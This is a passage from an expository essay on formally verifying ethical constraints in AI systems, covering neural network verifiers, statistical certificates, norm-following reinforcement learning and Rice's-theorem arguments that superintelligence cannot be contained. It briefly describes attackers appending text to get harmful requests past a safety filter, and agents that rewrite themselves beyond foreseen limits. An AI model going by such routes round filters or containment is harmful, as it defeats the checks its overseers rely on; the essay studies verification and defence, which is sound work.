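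The labels limit the method too. In Bay and Yearick's data, at least one of the 256 answers was correct for 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct for only 45%. A program that could recognise correct answers would have scored 88%. Mathematics problems often come with an answer key, but a complaints department has no equivalent for checking honesty.

Huang and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind. Let C measure how much rarer the ideal responses are in the model's output than in the output of an ideal policy, and let ε² be the scorer's mean squared error. For any method that only samples and scores, there are cases in which its expected quality falls short of the ideal by at least

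¼ √(C ε²),

however many samples it takes. If the ideal policy always gives one particular response, and the model gives it 5% of the time, then C = 1/0.05 = 20. With a mean squared error of 0.01, the shortfall is about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) similarly proves that best-of-N succeeds when the model gives good responses enough probability, and that without this some scoring rule will make it fail.

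Extra samples can also do harm. Huang and colleagues found that, on school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose with the number of samples and then fell, because the scorer increasingly picked answers that it overrated. The same can happen with violation labels. Suppose 5% of letters are acceptable and the labeller wrongly passes 1% of the others. Increasing the list from 32 letters to 90, to make an acceptable letter more likely, also raises the chance of including at least one wrongly passed letter from about 26% to about 58%.

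Often the best solution is to add a fixed option to the list, such as handing the complaint to a person. If that option is always acceptable, the list always contains something acceptable, and with accurate labels the 19% becomes the share of complaints that go to staff. The fixed option plays the same role as the veto in Arkin's governor, and like the veto, it does not help when delay is harmful, for example when the message comes from someone who has taken an overdose.

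### Formal Raising

In October 2026, Drechsler and Plump published a program that ranks candidate actions, as part of a proposal they call Formal Raising. The program takes a list of candidates "produced by an agent or planner" and compares them by the rule described earlier, at the highest priority where they differ. In the sample specification, protection of life has priority 100, avoiding serious harm 90, autonomy 70, non-manipulation 60, truthfulness 50, privacy 40 and keeping commitments 30. The numbers give only an order, so life does not count twice as much as truthfulness.

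Some rules, such as non-discrimination, can be "hard". The program rejects a discriminatory action whenever an alternative breaks no hard rule. Other exceptions follow from the priorities. In one scenario, an attacker asks where somebody is. Lying violates truthfulness, but telling the truth endangers a life, which has higher priority, so the program chooses the lie. It needs no separate rule that permits lying to attackers, and its output can still record that the lie violated truthfulness.

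If two actions violate the same number of properties at every priority, the program reports that the specification does not determine which to choose. Drechsler and Plump object to breaking such ties arbitrarily because it would give a false impression of ethical certainty. They suggest that a person could decide, someone could add more properties, or the system could fall back on a goal unrelated to ethics.

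Ties would be very common among a language model's outputs. The sample specification has eight yes-or-no properties, which allow 2⁸ = 256 combinations of violations. All 10⁹⁴⁰ texts therefore fall into at most 256 groups, and the program treats the texts within a group as equal. A computer can easily verify the ranking by running the comparison on all 65,536 ordered pairs of combinations, and the result covers every text the model could write. Assigning each text to the right group is the hard part.

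Drechsler and Plump leave this step to another component and call their guarantee conditional on it. In the attacker scenario, for instance, that component has to recognise that the person asking is an attacker. If it does not, telling the truth violates nothing and the program reveals the location. They also consider verifying arbitrary internals of a language model unrealistic with current techniques, and recommend specifying the parts around the model, such as tool calls and memory operations.

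### Two objections

Computers store steering angles with limited precision, and replies have a maximum length, so a complete list of options always exists in principle. This matters for the theoretical question of what an algorithm could decide. It is less relevant to engineers, because the number of options doesn't determine whether they can verify something. An adder for two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, far too many to test, yet engineers can prove it correct because the circuit repeats the same small step for each bit and the requirement is a formula. The requirement for the letters has no such formula. Even someone who had all 10⁹⁴⁰ texts on file would not know which were lies, since that depends on facts outside the text.

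The other objection is that the old governors also took their options from unverified planners, so nothing has been lost. This is right as far as the theorem goes. As Dennis and Fisher explain, the NAO proof covered only the governor. A proof about a program that ranks sampled letters would have the same form and be just as sound.

The objection does show that the older results were weaker than they may appear. A later consequence engine took a limited set of options from the robot's controller, and Dennis and Fisher observed that the controller must already have been using ethical considerations implicitly to generate them. The proof did not cover the controller, so it left out part of the ethical decision-making.

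That part is much larger with a language model, which composes every letter it sends, whereas the aircraft used its planner only in emergencies. Engineers can also check the planner's routes against a map to see whether it missed one, but they have no equivalent reference for the letters a model could have written.

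## Checking a learned policy directly

Engineers can examine a network directly even without a list of its possible actions. Its weights are fixed once training ends, so a statement such as "for every input in this region, the output stays below this limit" is either true or false, and software can often determine which. The region may contain infinitely many inputs, like the delivery robot's range of steering angles. But engineers have to express the region and the limit as numerical inequalities, which is much easier for some ethical constraints than for others.

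### Bounding the outputs

A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show the method. Let

y = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − x), for x between 0 and 1,

where ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The property to prove is that y is at most 1.5.

The simplest method, interval bounds, pushes the whole range of x through the formula one operation at a time. As x runs from 0 to 1, 2x − 1 runs from −1 to 1, so the first term lies between 0 and 1. The second term also lies between 0 and 1, so the sum is at most 2, which does not prove the property. The bound is loose because the first term reaches 1 only at x = 1 and the second only at x = 0, and the calculation ignores that both terms depend on the same x.

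Splitting the range at x = 0.5 is enough to prove the property. In the lower half, the first term is 0 and the second is at most 1, so y ≤ 1. In the upper half, the first term is at most 1 and the second is at most 0.5, so y ≤ 1.5. The true maximum is 1. More splits bring the bound closer to it, but intervals alone never reach it, because they give a bound of 1 + w on the last piece, where w is its width.

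Straight lines do better. Between 0 and 1, ReLU(2x − 1) is never greater than x, and ReLU(1 − x) is simply 1 − x. Hence

y ≤ x + (1 − x) = 1,

without any splitting. The strongest verifiers carry linear bounds like these through every layer of a network, and split the problem only where the bounds are still too loose. They often split on a neuron, treating separately the cases where its sum is positive and where it is negative. The number of cases can double with each neuron they split.

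Verifiers also search for a counterexample, usually first, because one input that violates the property disproves it. The search starts at a point in the region and repeatedly makes the small change to the input that would push the output furthest towards a violation. If the property were that y is at most 0.9, a search starting at x = 0.3 would move down to x = 0, where y = 1. If the search finds nothing, the verifier has to rely on bounds, and it may run out of time without an answer.

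### Aircraft advisories

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. This learned policy chooses from a short, complete list of actions but faces a continuous range of situations.

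In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks and checked them with a program called Reluplex. One is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The early checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The same problems are now routine. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs each settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds per combination. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47.

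The property about approaching aircraft comes close to an ethical constraint, since a false "clear of conflict" endangers people. A verifier can check it because "directly ahead and approaching" corresponds to a set of values for the five input numbers, and the forbidden advice is one of the five outputs. The proof covers only a single piece of advice, so it does not show that an aircraft following the network's advice for the next minute will avoid a collision. That also depends on how both aircraft move.

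### What the competitions handle

The competition has run every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 sets of problems in that year's main track. The 2026 main track had 24 sets with 3,373 problems. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%, by a proof or a counterexample. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent, Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

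The table gives the best tool's results on four of these sets, from Ladner and colleagues.

| Problem set | Inputs that vary | Weights in each network | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advisories | 5 | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 of 12 |
| Generated images of a vehicle ahead | 5 | 500,000 to 68 million | 20 of 21 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |

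The sets differ in difficulty by design. For the photographs, the proposers removed the cases that a basic method could already prove. Still, the third row shows that a network with millions of weights can be manageable if only a few inputs vary.

The controller problems involve sequences of actions, not just a single one. A safety certificate is a network that marks some of a system's states as safe. The verifier checks that no marked state breaks the safety constraint, and that the controller's next action from any marked state leads to another marked state. If both hold, a system that starts in a marked state stays safe forever, provided the equations describing its motion are right. These proofs cover an entire bounded state space, but so far only for systems described by a handful of numbers.

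Images are harder to specify because nobody can write inequalities that pick out all images of a pedestrian. Most image properties are therefore local. The proposer takes one photograph labelled by a person, and the verifier tries to prove that the network's answer stays correct if every pixel changes by at most a small amount. One network in the 2026 competition classified 83.5% of its test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify the correct answer for 66.0% of the test images when pixels changed by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. For networks trained to withstand changes of 8/255, accuracy was about 57% and certified accuracy about 35%. Such a proof covers only small changes to a particular photograph, so it doesn't guarantee a correct answer for the next photograph the camera takes.

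One way around this is to describe images by what they show. For the third row of the table, researchers trained a second network, the generator, to draw the view from a car, given the distance to the vehicle ahead and four numbers that vary the surroundings. "All images of a vehicle about ten metres away" then becomes a small region in the space of those five numbers. The verifier joins the two networks and checks that the estimated distance stays close to the true one for every image the generator can draw from that region. The result doesn't cover differences between those images and real roads, which are part of the model gap.

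Even the verdicts can be wrong. The competition's organisers counted 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples from the fourth-placed program, 58 from another established tool and one from the winner. Szász and colleagues showed that rounding can also make the network in use behave differently from the one in the proof. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that another program can check.

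### Nearer to ethics: disclosure and equal treatment

Of the competition's problem sets, safeNLP comes closest to an ethical duty. Its proposers were concerned about chatbots that must disclose that they are not human, as recent EU legislation requires, and about chatbots that give harmful medical advice. To make that disclosure, a chatbot first has to recognise that a user is asking whether it is human.

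The researchers took sentences in which users ask whether they are talking to a machine, and generated variants with typing errors, changed words and new phrasings. An existing language model, Sentence-BERT, turned each variant into a list of numbers, which the researchers shortened to 30 numbers. For each sentence, they then found the smallest box in this 30-dimensional space that contained all its variants. The property to verify is that a small classifier, with 128 hidden neurons and about 4,000 weights, gives the right label at every point in the box.

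A proof of this property covers infinitely many points, not just the variants people wrote. But it doesn't cover Sentence-BERT, so a new phrasing may land outside the box, where the proof guarantees nothing. The box may also contain sentences that mean something else, and the proof then guarantees that the classifier mislabels them. Above all, the property covers only recognising the question, so a chatbot behind the verified classifier could still answer that it is human. The proposers suggest using verified classifiers as filters around larger language systems.

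Equal treatment is more promising because it can be stated naturally as a comparison. A lender might require that changing only an applicant's sex never changes the decision. This is a hyperproperty, a requirement that compares several runs, so the verifier needs two copies of the network in one problem. The competition's old file format could not express this, but the format introduced in 2026 can. Problems about monotonicity, where a larger input must give a larger output, already have the same structure. NNV, one of the competing tools, has methods for certifying fairness, but Ladner and colleagues describe no fairness problem among those scored in 2026.

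Even a successful proof of this kind would cover only what the inequalities express. A lender's network can ignore the entry for sex and still disadvantage women through other entries, such as a career break. Whether that is unfair depends on a moral judgement about which differences between applicants are relevant.

### Certificates for language models

The transformers in the competition, the kind of network behind today's language models, are tiny. The two in the 2026 image problems have two or three layers each and 68,000 to 76,000 weights. Their proposers also replaced one standard component with another to make verification easier. These networks classified about 60% of test images correctly. The property to be verified was stability under a change of 1/255 per pixel. The developers of NeuralSAT, another competing tool, have begun work on bounds for large GPT models.

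Language models are hard to verify for reasons besides their size. A classifier runs once, but a language model runs 200 times to write a 200-token letter, and each run depends on the tokens already written, so bounds on the scores for the next token do not determine what the whole letter will contain. Verification would also require an exact definition of a misleading letter.

Some narrower claims can be certified within set bounds. For example, in 2023 Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed a way to protect a safety filter from text that an attacker adds to a harmful request. They run the filter on the request and on every version with up to d tokens cut from the end, and reject the request if the filter flags any version. If the filter flags the original request, the method also catches that request with any sequence of up to d tokens appended, because the original is among the shortened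 versions. With d = 20, the filter runs 21 times. The guarantee covers an enormous number of texts, but it holds only for harmful requests that the filter already flags, and it does not cover an attacker who rewords the request.

Statistical certificates treat the model as a black box, so they work at any size. Suppose a tester draws n prompts independently from the prompts that customers send, and none of the replies breaks the constraint. If the true violation rate is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the rate is then below

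1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 10,000 replies without a violation, the upper limit on the violation rate is about 0.03%, which would still allow 300 violations in a million letters. NNV's developers use a related statistical method for large networks and point out that its guarantees are only probabilistic.

This is the most widely applicable certificate for a language model, and it can cover an ethical constraint directly if somebody can recognise violations in the sample. Its weak point is the assumption that future prompts will come from the same distribution as the sample. Attackers do not choose prompts at random, and customers may ask different questions next year. Changing the model or temperature also requires a new sample.

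### Checking a finite table in place of the network

A second approach replaces the network and its surroundings with a finite model and checks the ethical constraint in that model. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) describe a drone that carries biohazardous material across a city to a hospital. The city is a small grid. Each move succeeds 70% of the time, and otherwise the wind pushes the drone in another direction. The drone loses one point for every step and gains ten at the hospital, so the highest-scoring policy takes the shortest route, which passes over a children's playground.

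They chose to state the obligation separately, in a logic that people can read, rather than add a penalty for the playground to the reward. Because the wind makes certainty impossible, they required the drone to avoid the playground with a probability of at least 0.75.

Their logic, called Expected Act Utilitarianism, builds on two phrases. An agent "sees to it that" A if it takes an action that guarantees A however events turn out. It "ought to see to it that" A if every optimal action, meaning one with the highest expected total reward, guarantees A. A version for policies requires that every optimal policy guarantee A. A can itself contain a probability, as the drone's obligation does.

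Under this definition, what an agent ought to do depends on its reward. The drone's reward favours the route over the playground, so "the drone ought to avoid the playground" is false. Designers can learn from this result, before the drone flies, that the reward they wrote does not support the norm they want. The result does not show that flying over children is acceptable.

In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) distinguish the explicit reward for the mission from an implicit reward, which nobody writes down, that would make the ethical obligation optimal. They observe that if no simple reward can capture the obligation, people need some other criterion for ranking courses of events, and a logical statement of that criterion would already contain the obligation. They acknowledge that this circularity is awkward for a logic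 that derives obligations from utility.

The model checker computes the optimal policy, deletes every action that this policy does not take, and passes what remains to Storm, the probabilistic model checker that Volk and colleagues describe. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas ran a larger test on the cart-pole problem, in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. Their model had 50,000 states and over three million transitions. For the formulas they list, checking whether the agent had a given obligation took 20 to 25 seconds on an old laptop. These formulas served to test the checker's speed and had no ethical content. One example is that the cart reaches one end of the track with a probability of at least 0.7.

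The method can also handle contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply after an agent has failed to meet another obligation. In one variant of the drone example, the drone ought to fly to a checkpoint. If the wind pushes it north instead, it ought to return to its starting point and try again. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas checked this by placing the drone in the wrong square and running the model checker from there.

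### What ties the table to the network

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas say the type of model they used for the cart-pole accurately abstracts neural policies, but they give no proof or error bound. Software built the model, a table, from recorded runs of a policy that acted at random. They then checked the best policy computed from that table, not a trained network. A network trained on the same task might choose different actions in some states, and the theorem would not apply to it.

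A bound on the error would supply the missing link. Suppose that from every state, the table's probabilities for the next state differ from those of the real system under the network's control by at most δ in total. Over T steps, the probability of any event can then differ by at most

T × δ.

If δ is 0.001 and a run lasts 200 steps, a proven 95% chance of avoiding the playground guarantees only a 75% chance in reality. Longer runs need a more accurate table. Establishing δ for every state of a physical system is difficult because the recorded runs may never have visited the dangerous states.

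Engineers can avoid half of this problem by proving a bound for all policies, as in the First Orchard game, but many useful constraints do not hold under every policy. For example, if a drone can reach the playground, it will do so under some policy.

### Repairing a policy

When a policy fails the check, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas repair it by adjusting the probability of each action in each state. They compute how a small change in these probabilities would affect the chance of avoiding the playground and the expected reward. Their best method increases the chance of avoidance whenever it is below 0.75 and otherwise increases the reward.

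The original policy had an expected reward of about 142 and almost always crossed the playground. Following the average of the two directions raised the chance of avoiding it to nearly 1 but cut the reward to just under 110. The alternating method achieved a reward of almost 120, and its chance of avoidance stayed close to 0.75. The designers therefore still have to check the final policy, since an intermediate one may fall slightly short.

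The drone could have avoided the playground with a probability of up to 0.998. Given a threshold of 0.75, it crossed in about one flight in four, because crossing saves time. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas say the threshold should come from a risk analysis and reflect the risk that stakeholders accept. The people who set it should expect the agent to use all the risk they allow.

In a follow-up, Makarova and Abbas present an algorithm that starts from a policy that meets the constraint and improves it one state at a time. It changes an action only if the change increases the reward and the policy still meets the constraint. They prove that the algorithm ends at a local optimum, where no single permitted change would help, though a better policy may exist. They tested it on models with four and six states. On the six-state model, where the constraint was to reach a goal while avoiding a hazard, they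 let the algorithm try random actions to escape poor solutions. At the best setting, 42 of 100 runs found the best policy.

Their proof appears to have a gap. The printed algorithm accepts a new action in a state if the chance of success from that state meets the threshold, but the constraint applies to the chance from the starting state. Suppose the threshold is 50%, and the start leads to state B with a probability of 60% and to a dead end otherwise. If B always leads to the goal, the chance of success from the start is 60%. The algorithm may then switch to a more rewarding action in B that succeeds half the time, since that meets the threshold. The chance from the start would fall to 30%, below the threshold. Recomputing the chance from the starting state after each change would fix this.

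### Norms as penalties during training

A drone's policy can also have too little memory to follow a norm well. In another variant, the drone may cross the playground if it visits a checkpoint for a safety inspection. Policies that visited the checkpoint scored below 40 because the drone's choice depended only on its current square, so it could not fly differently after the inspection. Restraining bolts give the agent the memory it needs.

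For each norm, a program builds an automaton, a machine with a few states that tracks the agent's progress on that norm. For a norm such as "after leaving home, reach the market before sunset", the automaton records whether the agent has left home and whether it has reached the market. The agent sees the automaton's state as well as its own surroundings, so it can act differently before and after an event.

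The original restraining bolts rewarded an agent for satisfying a formula, which works badly for conditional norms. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) explains why. A car satisfies "if pedestrians are at the crossing, stop" whenever there are no pedestrians. If it earns a reward each time, it may learn to dawdle on empty roads. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) therefore penalizes violations instead.

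The penalty for breaking a norm has to outweigh the points gained by breaking it. If one route earns 10 points and breaks a norm once, and another earns 6 and breaks none, the penalty has to exceed 4. Finding the right penalties by trial and error becomes laborious when several norms conflict. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, a 2025 paper by the same team (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan), describes a way to compute them.

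The designer ranks the norms. The target is a policy that violates the top norm as little as possible, then, among such policies, violates the second as little as possible, and so on, with the agent's own goal last. The algorithm first computes every policy that would be optimal for some choice of penalties. It picks the one that fits the ranking, then finds the smallest penalties that make this policy score higher than all the others. Neufeld and colleagues prove that any policy optimal under these penalties respects the ranking.

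The test was a game in which a merchant gathers wood and ore to sell at a market. The merchant's first norm is to reach the market before sunset, and the second is to avoid areas where bandits attack. With only the second norm, the merchant circled near home until time ran out, because every route to the market crosses a dangerous area. With both norms, it crossed the one dangerous area it could not avoid and stayed out of another, although crossing both would have earned more. The computed penalties were 15.5 for missing the market and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. Reaching the market is the more important norm but has the smaller penalty, probably because it already brings a reward.

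The theorem gives later violations less weight. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a violation 20 steps ahead counts as about 0.12 of one now. Two violations then weigh less than one now, so a policy can satisfy the theorem by committing the two later violations instead. This trade is questionable for an ethical norm, since harming someone later is not obviously better than harming someone now.

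The computation also takes a lot of time and memory. It may have to consider as many policies as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states, which is about 10¹⁴ for five actions and 20 states. For the merchant's two norms, it took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory.

### From tables to deep networks

In 2026, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler applied restraining bolts to neural networks in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*. Their agent plays Pac-Man, in which the player clears a maze of food while avoiding two ghosts. After eating a special pellet, the player can eat the ghosts for extra points. The "vegan" norm forbids eating ghosts. The "hungry" norm requires eating one before the score reaches 100, so the two conflict. A third norm requires the player to pause for a turn after eating a ghost.

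The earlier algorithm would be far too slow, so they searched for penalties by sampling. For each set of norms they tried 100 combinations of penalties, trained five networks with each and had every network play 1,000 games. They chose the combination with the best overall mark, which weights norms by importance and also counts the game score. They then trained 20 new networks with the chosen penalties, using two common training methods, DQN and PPO, and had each network play 10,000 games.

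Without norms, the networks ate about 3.7 ghosts per game. With the vegan norm, the average fell to 0.0089 for DQN and 0.0048 for PPO. The PPO figure is a reduction of more than 99.8%, but it also means that the 20 networks together ate about 960 ghosts in 200,000 games. Both types of network won more games than before but scored far fewer points, since eating ghosts earns many points.

Conflicting norms were harder to learn. With "hungry" ranked above "vegan", PPO broke the hungry norm in 3.6% of games and ate about one ghost per game, which is close to ideal. DQN broke it in 41% of games and won only 18%. Networks that learned from images of the screen also followed the vegan norm well, but training failed when the norms conflicted. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this failure to the long delay between ignoring a ghost and receiving the penalty.

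The guarantee is lost with deep networks for two reasons. Nobody has proved that the sampled penalties enforce the ranking, and even with the right penalties, the 2025 theorem applies only to optimal policies, which deep training is not guaranteed to reach. This leaves only a violation rate measured in a particular maze. The method also assumes that the software recognises violations correctly, for instance that it correctly identifies which ghost is blue. In Pac-Man, the game supplies this information.

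Neufeld and colleagues no longer wanted part of the guarantee that was lost. A strict ranking with collisions at the top would stop a self-driving car from making any journey, because every journey carries some risk of collision. Their overall mark instead lets a large improvement on a lesser norm outweigh a slight worsening on a greater one. This is sensible for driving, but it makes the specification harder to read. People affected by the car can debate whether safety ranks above punctuality more easily than whether a weight should be 10.

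A verifier could still check a network trained this way afterwards. One version of the Pac-Man agent takes 83 numerical features as input, including the ghosts' positions. If "an edible ghost is in the next square" corresponds to a region of those feature values, a verifier could try to prove that the network never moves into that square. Neufeld and colleagues did not attempt this, and the proof would not cover cases where a ghost runs into the player. For the version that learns from images, someone would first have to write inequalities defining which pixel arrangements show an edible ghost.

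## The argument that verification is impossible in principle

A faster computer or a better algorithm may help when a verifier runs out of time on a large network. Some researchers argue that such progress could never be enough, because Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, makes it impossible to verify how AI systems behave. The theorem is about computer programs in general and applies to an AI system only under certain premises.

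### Rice's theorem

The argument has three premises:

1. The policy may be any program at all.
2. The ethical constraint is a non-trivial property of behaviour. It depends only on what the program does in response to each input, and some programs satisfy it while others do not.
3. The verifier must always finish, and must correctly answer "complies" or "violates" for every policy.

Rice proved that if the first two premises hold, no verifier can meet the third. Whether a policy complies is then undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can decide every case correctly in finite time.

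*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) gives an intuitive version of the proof. Suppose the constraint is never to reveal a customer's card number, and V is a perfect verifier for it. A programmer can then write a policy that runs V on a copy of its own code and does the opposite of what V predicts. The policy prints a card number if V returns "complies", and prints "Good morning" and stops if V returns "violates". V is wrong in both cases, so it was not perfect.

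The proof needs all three premises. The policy must be free to include any code, even the verifier's. There must be one behaviour that complies and another that does not. V must finish, because otherwise the policy would wait forever for its answer and never act.

### From programs to AI

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, drew the best-known conclusion about AI. They start from the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can answer this for every program and input. Now take any program T and input I, and write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then harms people. T has no access to the outside world, so

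HaltHarm harms people if and only if T halts on I.

An algorithm that could recognise every harmful program would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. They conclude that nobody can compute a strategy that stops such a machine exactly when it would do harm.

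The proof applies to the machine only if it runs HaltHarm whenever its input tells it to. Such a machine harms people on some inputs, for example when T is a program that stops at once, so it is easy to show that the machine is not safe on every input. However, no algorithm can sort all of its inputs into harmful and harmless ones. A designer who wanted a safe machine would not build one that runs every program it receives.

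More recent papers extend the argument. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies it to systems that can compute anything computable and rewrite themselves. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) presents two barriers to certifying AI systems, one of which relies partly on Rice's theorem. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026), a position paper against treating alignment as a problem that people can solve once and for all, cites results of this kind.

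Agarwal also notes that Rice's theorem does not apply to language models with a fixed context window and finite numerical precision. Großmann accepts that the results concern the worst case and do not show that every restricted system is hard to verify.

### One program or all programs

The first premise is the easiest to reject. In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge points out that engineers want to know about particular programs, not arbitrary ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is pessimistic about containing powerful AI, observes that the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues applies only to arbitrary programs.

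One of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples now supports this objection. The busy beaver problem is to find how long a simple machine with n internal states can run before it halts, excluding machines that never halt. No algorithm can solve it for every n. When they wrote, even the five-state case was open, because nobody could prove that about 40 of the machines run forever. They suggested that predicting whether a far more complex AI will do harm must be harder still.

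Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) have since settled the five-state case in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*. Their proof, checked with the proof assistant Coq, establishes whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. The longest run that ends takes 47,176,870 steps. The general halting problem is still undecidable, but this did not prevent people from determining which five-state machines halt. Larger machines can run far longer, though. A six-state machine that Pavel Kropitz found in 2010 takes more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps to halt.

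A designer can also choose a policy that is easy to verify. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), the published version of their earlier paper, Melo, Máximo and colleagues propose starting from a few operations with proven properties and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties. This yields infinitely many systems that are guaranteed to have them. The filter for card numbers works similarly. No algorithm can decide which programs print 16 digits in a row, but any program whose output must pass through the filter will comply.

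It is less clear how far this approach can go. One example from Melo and colleagues is a function that keeps a classifier's confidence between 0 and 1. Nobody knows how to build a system that writes good letters from parts with proven ethical properties. Training finds the weights by trial and adjustment, without producing a proof that the system has such properties.

### Properties and answers

The second premise requires the constraint to concern behaviour. Gumbau Mezquita notes that properties of a program's text, such as having at most 100 states, are decidable. Some of these properties are useful because they guarantee behaviour. A program that contains no instruction for sending email, and cannot load or create other code, will never send email, so an engineer can rule out that behaviour by checking the text. The check will reject some programs that would never send email, such as one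 that never reaches its email instruction, but it will not accept any program that would.

The premise also assumes that somebody has defined the constraint precisely, which nobody has done for deception. Rice's theorem applies to both "never print 16 digits in a row" and "never deceive a customer", so it cannot explain why the second is so much harder to verify.

The third premise rules out a verifier that sometimes answers "unknown", as network verifiers do whenever they run out of time. A verifier that may give this answer need not make any errors. Alfonseca and colleagues write that the best anyone can hope for is a small but positive error rate when deciding whether a machine is harmful, but that is true only if the verifier must always answer yes or no.

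A program that always answers "unknown" makes no errors, so a verifier's value also depends on how often it gives a definite answer about the policies that people want to use. Rice's theorem doesn't determine that rate, so researchers have to measure it.

### Networks with something unlimited

A trained network with a fixed input size performs a fixed amount of arithmetic and then stops. Melo and colleagues point out that if its input has L bits, a computer can in principle run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and check every output. Whether every output passes is therefore decidable, but the check would never finish in practice for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a context of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ full-length prompts.

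Proofs that questions about neural networks are undecidable assume that the system has some unlimited resource. For transformers, Agarwal relies on work by Jorge Pérez and colleagues, among others. They showed that a transformer can imitate any computer program if its internal values can have any number of digits. Deployed models, however, store each value in a fixed number of bits.

*Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar result for an agent whose neural network repeatedly observes the state of its environment and acts, with the environment changing after each action. No algorithm can decide for every such system whether it will eventually reach a given kind of state.

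Their proof stores the memory of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, in the digits of two numbers. The machine reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time. One number holds the symbols to the left of the current cell, starting with the nearest, and the other holds those to the right. Suppose the left-hand number is 0.12. If the machine writes a 2 in the current cell and moves right, the new left-hand number is

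(2 + 0.12) × 0.1 = 0.212.

Multiplying by 10 and dropping the whole-number part takes a symbol off again. A ReLU network can do this arithmetic, so the loop can carry out any computation. Predicting where it ends up would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

In the main version of the proof, the environment does all the computing and the agent's network always outputs the same action, so the difficulty comes from the loop and the endless digits, not from anything the network has learned. The result also does not rule out proofs about particular systems. The safety certificates in the verification competition prove that certain controllers stay safe forever, the kind of question no algorithm can answer for all systems.

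### Agents with memory and tools

Defenders of the impossibility argument can reply that an agent is more than a network. A language model that reads and writes files can work like the control unit of a Turing machine, with the files as its tape. It can also write a program and run it, so its next action may be any program, as in the first premise. Melo and colleagues concede that putting a halting network in a loop can make the whole system undecidable. They propose a step counter that forces the agent to stop after a set number.

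Real agents usually run within fixed limits. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) points out that engineers run tools with a timeout, fix the size of the context and store every value in a set number of bits. Despite its title, the paper proves that under these limits an algorithm can decide whether an agent acts unsafely on a given input. The algorithm simulates the run, which must either end or start repeating itself, and checks each request the agent makes to a tool.

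The result assumes an exact test for dangerous requests. Such a test can exist for whether a command deletes a file in a particular folder, but whether a program would do damage if run is a question about its behaviour, and so is undecidable for arbitrary programs. If engineers limit the size of the programs, there are only finitely many, and a complete table of the dangerous ones exists. But the paper also shows that no algorithm can produce the right table for every size limit. The answers for the five-state machines form such a table, and it took a large collaboration to work them out for that one size.

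The reply about memory is therefore partly right. Every physical agent is finite, but a one-terabyte disk can be in about 2 to the power of eight trillion states. Melo and colleagues accept that such a large theoretical limit is no help, and suggest aiming for something like 2⁸⁰ steps, which is about 10²⁴ and still at the edge of what computers could do.

Agents that rewrite themselves raise a further problem. Gumbau Mezquita objects to Melo and colleagues that, although exhaustive search can certify one finite system, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary safety statement holds in every finite system. This follows from a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. The result matters little to a designer who knows which computer the agent will run on, but it would matter if the agent could turn itself into a system nobody had foreseen.

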